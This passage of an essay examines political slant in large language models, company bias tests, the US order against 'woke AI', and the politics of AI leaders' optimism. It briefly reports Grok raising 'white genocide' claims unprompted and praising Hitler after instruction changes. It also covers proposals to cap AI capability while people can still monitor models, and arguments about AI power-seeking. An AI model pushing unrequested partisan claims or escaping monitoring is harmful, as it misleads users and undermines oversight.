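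Even when the prompt was neutral, every model took the same stance in most of its answers on at least 70% of the issues. Sometimes that stance was neutral, as with GPT-4o-mini on the ethics of abortion. But GPT-4o-mini consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, two issues that divide Americans. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues where they could be compared with American voters who had answered questions on a political website. On a scale from –1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), the models were on average about 0.3 from the Democrats and 0.8 from the Republicans. On half of the issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. For example, Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty, while all the models opposed it.

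Twenty issues may not represent American politics, and the models date from 2024. But other studies using different methods also find that the slant persists when prompts are reworded. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions. Smaller models sometimes switched sides when the researchers rephrased the prompt, but the overall ideological pattern stayed the same. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models, found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. It also found that measures of bias were often unstable and that the models leaned left by less than earlier work had suggested. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight open-weight models in 14 languages, concludes that running the questionnaire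 once is unreliable, but that averaging over many wordings and formats is stable and affordable.

IssueBench found that eight models from Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI were almost identical on most issues, which is evidence against the idea that each maker's politics shape its model. The two clear exceptions concerned Chinese politics. Alibaba's Qwen was the only model to write neutrally about China's internet restrictions and favourably about its political system. Buyl and colleagues found much more variety, partly because their method removes what models have in common and magnifies the remaining differences. They also tested in six languages and included Gemini and Grok, which IssueBench did not. The two studies are compatible if models share a slant that is progressive by American standards but differ by maker on subjects that matter a great deal to the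 maker or its government.

### Four possible causes

A shared slant could have come from the text the models learned from. Developers first train a model on a huge body of writing, a stage called pretraining, which produces a "base" model that only continues text. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by showing it good answers and rewarding it for answers that human raters, or models trained to imitate them, prefer. The slant could enter at this stage, through the raters' politics or the company's guidelines for them. It could also come from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company can put in front of every conversation. Developers could create a slant deliberately through their choice of text, raters or instructions, but any of these can also produce a slant that nobody wanted.

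Comparing a base model with its finished version shows at which stage a slant appears. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs of small open-weight models. They wrote short stories about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and which less. They kept only the stories for which the models usually chose the other country when the question changed from "more" to "less", and they swapped the countries' order to cancel any preference for the first one named.

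Alibaba's base model was close to neutral about China, although Alibaba had trained it mostly on Chinese text. The finished version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. It also favoured the invented country "Zhaodong" over the invented "Bretherland", so its preference did not depend only on facts about China. Telling it to be neutral reduced the preference by 56% on one question and 36% on the other.

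Post-training moved six of the seven companies' models in the direction one would expect from the company's home country. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided would still occur one time in eight. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved against China. Of the four Chinese models, only Alibaba's ended up clearly in China's favour. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell whether a national slant is deliberate or a side effect of training for something else. Alibaba's slant may also not reflect its staff's politics, since Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

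Other research points to pretraining as the source of bias. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), base models were more biased than finished ones (0.432 against 0.346 on the study's measure), and both showed the same broad patterns. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a better-controlled experiment in which researchers swapped the post-training data of two families of models. The models' biases still mostly followed their pretraining. The experiment measured cognitive biases (systematic errors of reasoning), so the result may not apply to politics. Repeating the swap and testing the models on political questions would be a good way to settle the matter. Another, suggested by Bladon and Bent, is to test an open model at each stage of its training.

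Separating the remaining causes would take different evidence. To isolate the effect of the raters, a company could train the same model twice with politically different groups of raters. Changing a system prompt is much cheaper than training a model twice. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt makes many models more neutral and more trusted.

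A developer's intent is the hardest thing to establish from a model's answers. Röttger and colleagues note in IssueBench that models may favour same-sex marriage because OpenAI's guidelines tell them to "encourage fairness and kindness", without any partisan aim. They also cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be truthful tended to make them lean left. Evidence of intent must therefore come from what companies write and say, and from the timing of their changes.

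### Written values and sudden changes

Anthropic published a "constitution" describing its intentions for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) explains that Claude had struggled to apply the old rules to new situations. The new version relies more on principles and lists safety and ethics among its core priorities. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training to generate examples and rank answers. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude and warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match that vision.

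The constitution is political in the sense that a private company chooses, without asking the public, which values an assistant used by millions should follow. Anthropic's most directly political choices are easier to see in its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which lists character traits the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. These traits pass Miller's test for artefacts because they are hard to explain without mentioning a political value, in this case even-handedness rather than a party's programme. Business customers who build on Claude can also set it up to reflect their own views.

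xAI's changes to Grok are better evidence of an owner's politics reaching a model. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had promoted, in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started to publish its prompts. In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk called the answer a major fail, accused Grok of parroting the "legacy media" and said that he was working on it. In early July xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

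Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised and blamed a separate update, which had revived old instructions to match the tone of users' posts and not to fear offending the politically correct. The complaint followed by new instructions is good evidence that Musk wanted to change Grok's politics. The Hitler posts are weaker evidence of his aims, since the company removed them and he had no obvious reason to want them. They do show that a few lines of instruction can change a model's output a lot, including in ways its owner did not choose.

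### The companies test themselves

In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic phrased in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, itself one of the models under test, scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

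- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- giving personal political opinions
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

On OpenAI's test of political bias, where lower scores mean less bias, GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than earlier models, whose scores reached 0.138. Charged liberal prompts biased the models' answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to politics.

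Anthropic's test of political even-handedness used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair consisted of requests for the same kind of help from opposite political sides. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as tied.

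Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers, including Claude's. To check for favouritism, it had GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two models agreed on 92% of even-handedness ratings, compared with 85% agreement between human graders. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they disagreed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that did not do what the user had asked. A more serious problem is that Anthropic gave Claude a system prompt telling it to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt. Anthropic discloses this and says that such prompts can appreciably change the result, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly reflect the prompt.

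Neither test contradicts IssueBench, because a model can help both sides equally well when they ask for arguments and still lean one way when someone just asks for an essay on carbon emissions. OpenAI's test does include neutral questions, but its own model grades the answers for balance. Anthropic's test would also miss behavior like Grok's in May 2025, when it raised a political subject that nobody had asked about. Both tests focus on American politics.

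### The order against "woke AI"

The companies published these tests while the US government was making neutrality a requirement for the language models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output on purpose, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

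Trump's order assumes that makers can build their politics into a machine, as Winner argued and the neutrality thesis denies. Its main example, an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, the American founders and Vikings, is real. But the only ideology it singles out as a danger is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), in which it includes unconscious bias and systemic racism. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that President Biden's order on AI had warned of systems that deepen existing inequities, and that Trump takes the inverse view. Nine months before Trump signed his order, Buyl and colleagues cautioned that rules demanding neutrality are open to political abuse because nobody can define neutrality well.

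The order's requirements are milder than its language. It covers only what the government buys, allows exceptions for national security systems, and lets a company meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. If an agency cancels a contract because the company broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the company pays the decommissioning costs. In December, the president's budget office (OMB) issued detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets companies evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinise existing contracts.

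A published bias test is therefore useful to a company that wants federal customers. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's test in the context of the administration's campaign. The timing doesn't prove that the order prompted the test, because Anthropic had been training for even-handedness since early 2024 and reporting bias results since February 2025. The order may have affected how publicly the companies presented such work.

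### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no company could fully comply with a demand for neutrality. They reason that a position midway between left and right is still a position, that silence helps whichever side is already stronger, and that even the ideal of neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance, over others. Neutrality is also hard in practice, because people produce the training text and rate the answers, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular person a slanted answer. In OpenAI's results, even the answers the company wrote as examples of objectivity did not score a perfect zero for bias.

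Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, so one answer can be more neutral than another even if none is perfectly neutral. This avoids an objection Pitt could make, that their argument is as empty as calling all technology value-laden because it applies to every possible answer. Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways of getting closer to neutrality. A model can refuse a political question, avoid answering it directly, set out all the reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, adapt to each user's politics, or publish its overall slant. The last method is to give people a choice of systems with different biases.

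Each method has a drawback. Refusing to answer is safe but doesn't help someone who needs information, and presenting every reasonable view requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable. Stating only a fact can also suggest an opinion. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, it may seem to endorse that share.

Fisher and colleagues also tested how models handle different kinds of question. GPT-4o set out several views on 99.3% of political-opinion questions, while on about 21% of them DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling its bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious. Asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it presented several sides 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. The researchers counted this as a fault because they had decided that a model should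 simply affirm those rights. Many people would agree, but that decision is political, as the researchers' own argument implies.

Most current models lean the same way, as Fisher and colleagues note and IssueBench confirms, so choosing between differently biased systems would not help much yet. In the meantime, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings, the sources of its training data and the make-up of the teams that built and tested it, with separate versions for different countries. They leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what goes on the label. The disclosure option in Trump's order is similar but far less detailed.

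## Is optimism about AI a political position?

The views of AI companies' leaders are easier to find than those of their staff, because several leaders have published long and mostly optimistic essays about where AI is going. Critics call that optimism a free-market ideology, while Marc Andreessen, its loudest defender, says it isn't a political philosophy at all. They disagree partly because "optimism" covers four claims that people often make together:

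- a forecast: AI will bring large benefits
- a judgement: the benefits will outweigh the harms
- a market claim: lightly regulated markets will deliver the benefits
- a prescription: the state should not slow AI down

An optimistic forecast about AI will turn out true or false whatever anyone wants. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and AI has since done this in mathematics. People can believe a forecast for political reasons, or use it to win a political argument, but that doesn't make the forecast political.

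The judgement needs values as well as facts, because somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit and how to weigh a patient whom AI cures against a clerk whose job it takes. This becomes political when some people gain and others lose. The market claim is about cause and effect, so economists can test parts of it, but left and right have also argued about it since the Industrial Revolution. The prescription is plainly political, since it concerns what governments should do.

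Someone can believe that AI will do more good than harm and still support regulating it, just as most people think aeroplanes do far more good than harm and still want them inspected. The overall balance doesn't determine whether a particular rule would improve it. Suppose that unregulated AI would bring benefits worth 100 and harms worth 40, a net gain of 60. A testing rule that reduced the benefits by 5 and the harms by 20 would raise the net gain to 75, so an optimist should support it. A clumsier rule that reduced the benefits by 30 and the harms by 10 would lower the net gain to 40, so a pessimist should oppose it too.

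A person can expect AI to bring large benefits without believing that those benefits will come from markets, because a government can pay for a technology or give it away. People can also oppose new AI laws without expecting large benefits. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype may oppose them because they see little to regulate.

### What philosophers mean by techno-optimism

Few philosophers had analysed techno-optimism closely before John Danaher's *Techno-optimism* (2022), which defines it as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Peter Königs also took up the question of definition that year, in *What Is Techno-Optimism?* Someone who credits technology with most of what is good in modern life but expects a war to ruin everything is a techno-optimist under the looser and more common definition, that technology brings far more good than harm,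 but not under Danaher's. Neither definition mentions markets or the state.

Danaher discusses five objections to optimism about technology, and the AI leaders' essays illustrate several of them. One is that optimists assume values that other people reject. Another is the treadmill objection, that people get used to improvements and end up no happier. Altman more or less describes this when he writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", although he means it as reassurance. The others are that technological growth may be unsustainable, that optimism is irrational, and that technology is not enough without good institutions.

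Danaher concludes that strong versions of techno-optimism can't be defended but a modest one may be. The modest version relies on people's ability to act together to make technology turn out well. It gives its holders a reason to care about laws and institutions, since good outcomes depend on them. It therefore doesn't support leaving AI unregulated, although it doesn't determine which laws to pass.

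### Andreessen makes all four claims

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. His forecast goes far beyond AI. Jones (2023) quotes his belief that the world's population can easily grow to 50 billion or more, and then far more once people settle other planets. Andreessen also writes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates.

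VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto* summarises his claim that technological progress, powered by free markets, will invariably make society better. "Invariably" is hard to defend. Andreessen's best evidence is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create, which leaves 98% for everyone else. This is a good reply to people who think that technology mainly enriches its inventors. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century, when the government regulated drugs and aircraft, so it can't show that lighter regulation would have done better. It also doesn't show how the 98% was divided.

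Andreessen also writes in the manifesto that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He lists ideas he considers enemies of progress, including existential risk, the precautionary principle, tech ethics, and trust and safety (the industry's term for preventing abuse on online services).

Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", and says that its supporters include people on the left and on the right. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen is right that the manifesto belongs to no party, and Democrats can share his hopes for cheap energy and new medicines. But when he compares regulation to murder, he takes a position on what governments may do.

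Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two British media theorists, had described the same mixture of beliefs in *The Californian Ideology* (1995). They argued that the West Coast technology industry had combined the counterculture's love of personal freedom with the free-market right's dislike of the state. People who disagreed about almost everything else could agree that computers would set individuals free if governments stayed away. Barbrook and Cameron used "ideology" in the critical sense, arguing that the belief let well-paid technical workers think of themselves as rebels while ignoring the poverty and racial division around them.

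Their main evidence is historical. The American government paid for the early internet, and defence contracts and public universities built up California's electronics industry. The French state put millions of people online in the 1980s by giving away terminals for its Minitel network. Andreessen himself helped to write Mosaic, the web browser that made his name, at a publicly funded computing centre at the University of Illinois.

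This history weakens the market claim more than the forecast. Barbrook and Cameron had high hopes for digital technology themselves, but they wanted a mixed economy to develop it. Still, the history doesn't entirely refute the market claim. A defender can say that the state is good at paying for early research while private companies are better at turning it into products people want, and can point out that the open internet eventually displaced Minitel.

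### Altman's forecast and his changing prescriptions

In June 2025 Altman made a forecast nearly as bold as Andreessen's, but in a much milder tone. He wrote that the "takeoff" towards superintelligence had started, that robots might soon build other robots, and that by 2035 people would have made discoveries that are hard to imagine now. He thought life in the 2030s might not be very different in the ways that matter most, because people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

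He wants developers to first solve the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term. He then wants them to make superintelligence cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He thinks users should have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on".

Altman's plan includes neither the market claim nor the prescription. He does not say that competition alone would keep superintelligence from becoming concentrated, and the "broad bounds" sound like something a legislature might set. But he doesn't say who would do any of this. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, reads the essay as a way of saying that everything will be fine, "so don't regulate me". He complains that Altman asks for an early public conversation and then avoids having it.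 The complaint is fair, but what Altman leaves out is weak evidence of what he wants from governments.

Altman's other statements are better evidence. His policy proposals have changed a good deal while his forecast has stayed much the same. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. That month Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, in *Governance of superintelligence*, suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. In June 2026 he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation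 that could slow the development of the most advanced models when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. These changes show that his forecast does not determine which policies he supports.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They gave this as their reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

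NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they proposed two principles for the industry. First, developers should agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may be, and raise them as safety measures improve and people become more capable. The worry is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it. Second, a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have improved.

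OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is convenient because developers already track it, but the score depends on which text they use and misses much of what a model learns in post-training.

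The proposal contradicts Andreessen's view that slowing AI is always wrong. It doesn't contradict the prescription, which is about the state, because Altman and Brockman ask for shared industry standards and mention no law. A person could support their limits and still oppose every AI bill in Congress. But the choice they describe is political. Altman wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be, and companies that agreed on a limit among themselves would be making that decision for everyone else. He added that this position didn't come naturally to him because he loves technological acceleration, but that he loves people more.

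### Amodei: a bold forecast and a regulator

Amodei's essays show most clearly that a person can accept some of the claims without accepting the rest. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the forecast about as strongly as anyone does. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He expects it to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

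He reaches this figure by asking what intelligence can speed up and what it can't. Cells grow at a fixed speed, clinical trials take years, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. But he thinks a handful of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that the same few people often make them. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone saw how to use it. Amodei infers that someone clever enough to make the connection could already make many such discoveries, and that AI could make them at least ten times faster. Each step of this argument is a claim about how biology or research works, so a biologist can dispute it without mentioning politics.

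Amodei is less hopeful where politics decides the outcome. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy or peace, because it can help both sides in a conflict and is likely to improve surveillance and propaganda. He trusts markets to make new treatments cheap in rich countries, but thinks poor countries will also need philanthropy, political effort and better government. He writes that a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year is "not what happens by default". Unlike Andreessen, he admits that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with".

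Amodei turned to the risks of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thinks humanity's chances are good if it acts carefully. He rejects "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the danger. He also disputes the argument that training will inevitably teach advanced AI to seek power, because it assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, and researchers have found that models are much messier. But he has a milder worry that some of the strange behaviour models often show could be both persistent and destructive.

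In that essay Amodei wanted some government action, but no more than necessary. His reasons for limiting it were ones Andreessen might accept: regulations often backfire, can destroy economic value, and coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right. But he also wanted the government to stop sales of advanced chips to China, which is a large restriction on a market.

By June 2026, Amodei had changed his policy recommendations. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for binding rules modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He said he had changed his position because of new evidence, above all the hacking abilities of Anthropic's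 own Claude Mythos Preview. He was no less optimistic about AI's benefits.

He wants lighter regulation of what AI produces. Drug regulators, for example, assume that most new drugs will fail, and they typically take seven or eight years to approve one. He fears that this system will be overwhelmed if AI produces many good drugs at once. He wants regulators to prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and to speed up approvals. He also supports wage insurance, and possibly a universal basic income paid for by taxes on companies or capital gains, in case AI permanently reduces the demand for workers.

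Andreessen and Amodei both cite the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners can never gather all the knowledge spread among buyers and sellers. Andreessen uses the argument to defend free markets against the state. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the knowledge to make good decisions, so until 2026 he backed only disclosure rules. He then concluded that the risks had become clear enough to regulate. The two men disagree about how much a regulator can know, and optimism about AI does not settle that question.

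Amodei's position is no less political than Andreessen's. He wants a foreign policy in which a coalition of democracies gains a decisive lead in AI and keeps the supply of chips from its rivals. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pausing AI altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. This view is close to Danaher's modest optimism, and Amodei sees it as a reason to legislate.

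### What a delay costs

Andreessen's "murder" argument is based on the lives lost to delay. Nick Bostrom estimated the loss from delaying space settlement in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Our local supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars. If people could one day settle around each of them, ten billion to a star, 10²³ people could be alive at once. Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in getting there loses about a hundred trillion possible lives. *Astronomical Waste* is nonetheless the paper behind the longtermist case for putting existential risk first, although this estimate alone would suggest that nothing matters more than speed.

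Bostrom then compared delay with extinction. If the good future would last a billion years, a ten-year delay would remove a hundred-millionth of it, while extinction would remove all of it. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in a hundred million. By the same reasoning, Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

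The result changes when the calculation includes only people who are alive today. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. A ten-year delay would then lead to 300 million deaths that AI could have prevented, while extinction would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 3.75 percentage points (300 million divided by eight billion), which is almost four million times the reduction required in Bostrom's version. Someone who thinks that a ten-year delay would lower the risk by one point should therefore favor delay under Bostrom's calculation but not under this one.

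The case for delay also depends on how long humanity can expect to last. In Thorstad's example, the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, so humanity can expect about five more centuries if it survives this one. Ten years is 2% of that, so a ten-year delay would need to lower the risk by roughly two percentage points to be worthwhile.

All three calculations also need an estimate of how a delay would change the risk, and most of the practical disagreement is about that estimate. Andreessen's argument works if delay doesn't reduce the risk, because then only the lives lost by waiting count. If a pause let an authoritarian state build the technology first, as Amodei fears, it could raise the risk, and even Bostrom's arithmetic would favour speed. If researchers used the extra time to learn how to control advanced AI, the same arithmetic would favour waiting. The calculations can't settle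 which of these would happen, whether to count people who don't exist yet, which is a moral choice, or how much weight to give people who are sick today, who would be harmed most by waiting.

### Is pessimism just as political?

Optimists can reply that their critics have politics too. Pessimism divides in the same way, into a forecast of great harm, a judgement that the harm outweighs the benefits, a claim that competition between companies makes the harm worse, and a prescription that the state should step in. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That bill is as political as anything in Andreessen's manifesto.

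Pessimists can also separate their predictions from their policy views. Someone may fear that AI will cause a catastrophe and still oppose a strong regulator, perhaps because governments would use its powers for surveillance or because a badly written law would push development abroad. Amodei gave this kind of reason for caution about regulation in January 2026. The reply therefore works against anyone who calls optimism ideological but treats pessimism as common sense.

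But regulating AI looks more political than leaving it alone, because leaving it alone is the existing policy in much of the world. Nobody has to pass a law to do nothing, as they would to license models, but doing nothing also has consequences, since it lets the companies decide how fast to go and what risks to take. Fisher and colleagues argued that a chatbot's silence on a dispute helps whichever side is already stronger, and the same is true of a government's silence. People who want no regulation therefore need to argue for their position too, though this doesn't make regulation right.

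### Who gains from the belief

Critics of AI company leaders often point to their financial interests. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as more like "pitches" than attempts to think about the future. Even fasterplease, a sympathetic pro-growth writer, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*.

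A belief can be true even if the people who hold it profit from it. A drug company profits from saying that its vaccine works, and the vaccine may work. But the company's financial interest makes its word weaker evidence. Suppose that the head of an AI company would praise its prospects 95 times out of 100 if they were good, and 90 times out of 100 if they were poor. Hearing the praise should then raise the odds that the prospects are good by only about 6%. Other people can check the reasons someone gives, however, so Amodei's argument about CRISPR is as good or bad as it would be if a retired biologist had made it.

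Critics can use the same method against people who warn about AI. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Amodei's warnings serve Anthropic because the regulation he wants would put his associates in charge of testing its rivals. If optimism helps a company attract customers and fear helps it win favourable rules, then its interests can explain whatever its leader says, and pointing to them doesn't help anyone decide who is right.

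The argument is stronger if we specify which belief a company needs. After Amodei's November essay, thezvi argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "has to take this position", meaning that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the field and pull other companies towards better practices, which would make no sense if nobody could build advanced AI safely. So Anthropic needs the danger to be serious enough to justify its existence, yet manageable enough to justify building AI. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. That is good evidence that his fear did not come from the company's interests, but it doesn't show where his confidence that the risks are manageable came from.

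Actions that require sacrifice reveal more about developers' beliefs than essays do. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost", and Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. These decisions are some evidence, although both accounts come from the companies themselves and both decisions are good publicity. Political donations are another such action. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported in April that Brockman was a leading donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports policies friendly to the AI industry. Seven months later he put his name to the proposal for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, and his future donations will be better evidence of that than the proposal.

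## Do the people who build AI share one ideology?

Altman, Amodei and Andreessen want different things from governments, but they are only three of the thousands of people who build and fund AI. Researchers have surveyed larger groups, including effective altruists, technology founders and people who publish papers about AI. Some members of these groups work at the leading companies, but none of the surveys specifically sampled the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

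### Effective altruists and technology founders

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, surveys the movement every year or two. Of the 2,078 respondents to its 2024 survey, about 70% described themselves as left or centre-left, 12% as centrist, 7% as libertarian and fewer than 5% as right-leaning. The sample was 69% male and 75% white, and the median age was 31, up from 25 in 2014. People chose whether to take part, and nobody has a list of all effective altruists to check the results against. The organisers suspect that the survey underrepresents people who are only loosely involved.

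Effective altruists agree less about causes than about party politics. More than a third of respondents put climate change near the top of their priorities, while about as many thought it should get little or no funding, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* At least half thought every cause on the list deserved significant resources. These figures cover the whole movement, and members who work at AI companies may think differently.

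Technology founders also lean left, with one large exception. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They contacted 4,245 people in February 2017 and got 691 responses, of which they used the 603 from American citizens and residents. Most respondents were millionaires. Three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in the 2016 election, and 9% had supported Trump. Higher taxes on incomes above $1 million had 83% support, and 82% wanted universal health care even if it raised taxes.

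But 82% of the founders also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted trade unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of people who donated to the Democrats. On regulation overall, the founders were close to Republican donors. Only 24% said they would like a government that did nothing beyond defence and policing, compared with 44% of Democrats in the general public, so they were not libertarians. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes their position as letting markets operate and redistributing the income afterwards.

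Founders stand to benefit from light regulation, and Broockman and Malhotra accept that this explains some of the founders' views. But they also found evidence that values matter. The founders opposed regulation of other industries about as much as regulation of their own. Computer science students at Stanford, who had not yet founded anything, already held many of the same views, while biology students did not.

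Amodei's support for wage insurance and perhaps a universal basic income would fit these founders' views well, but his call for a regulator that can block new models would not. The survey was taken in 2017, before the present AI industry existed and before Musk and Andreessen backed Trump. It also covered founders from every part of the technology industry, so it can't show what the founders of AI companies think now, let alone what their engineers think.

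### What AI researchers hope and fear

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its latest survey, it wrote in December 2024 to 19,874 people who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, respondents gave on average an 18% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported a median of 5% for the survey a year earlier. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

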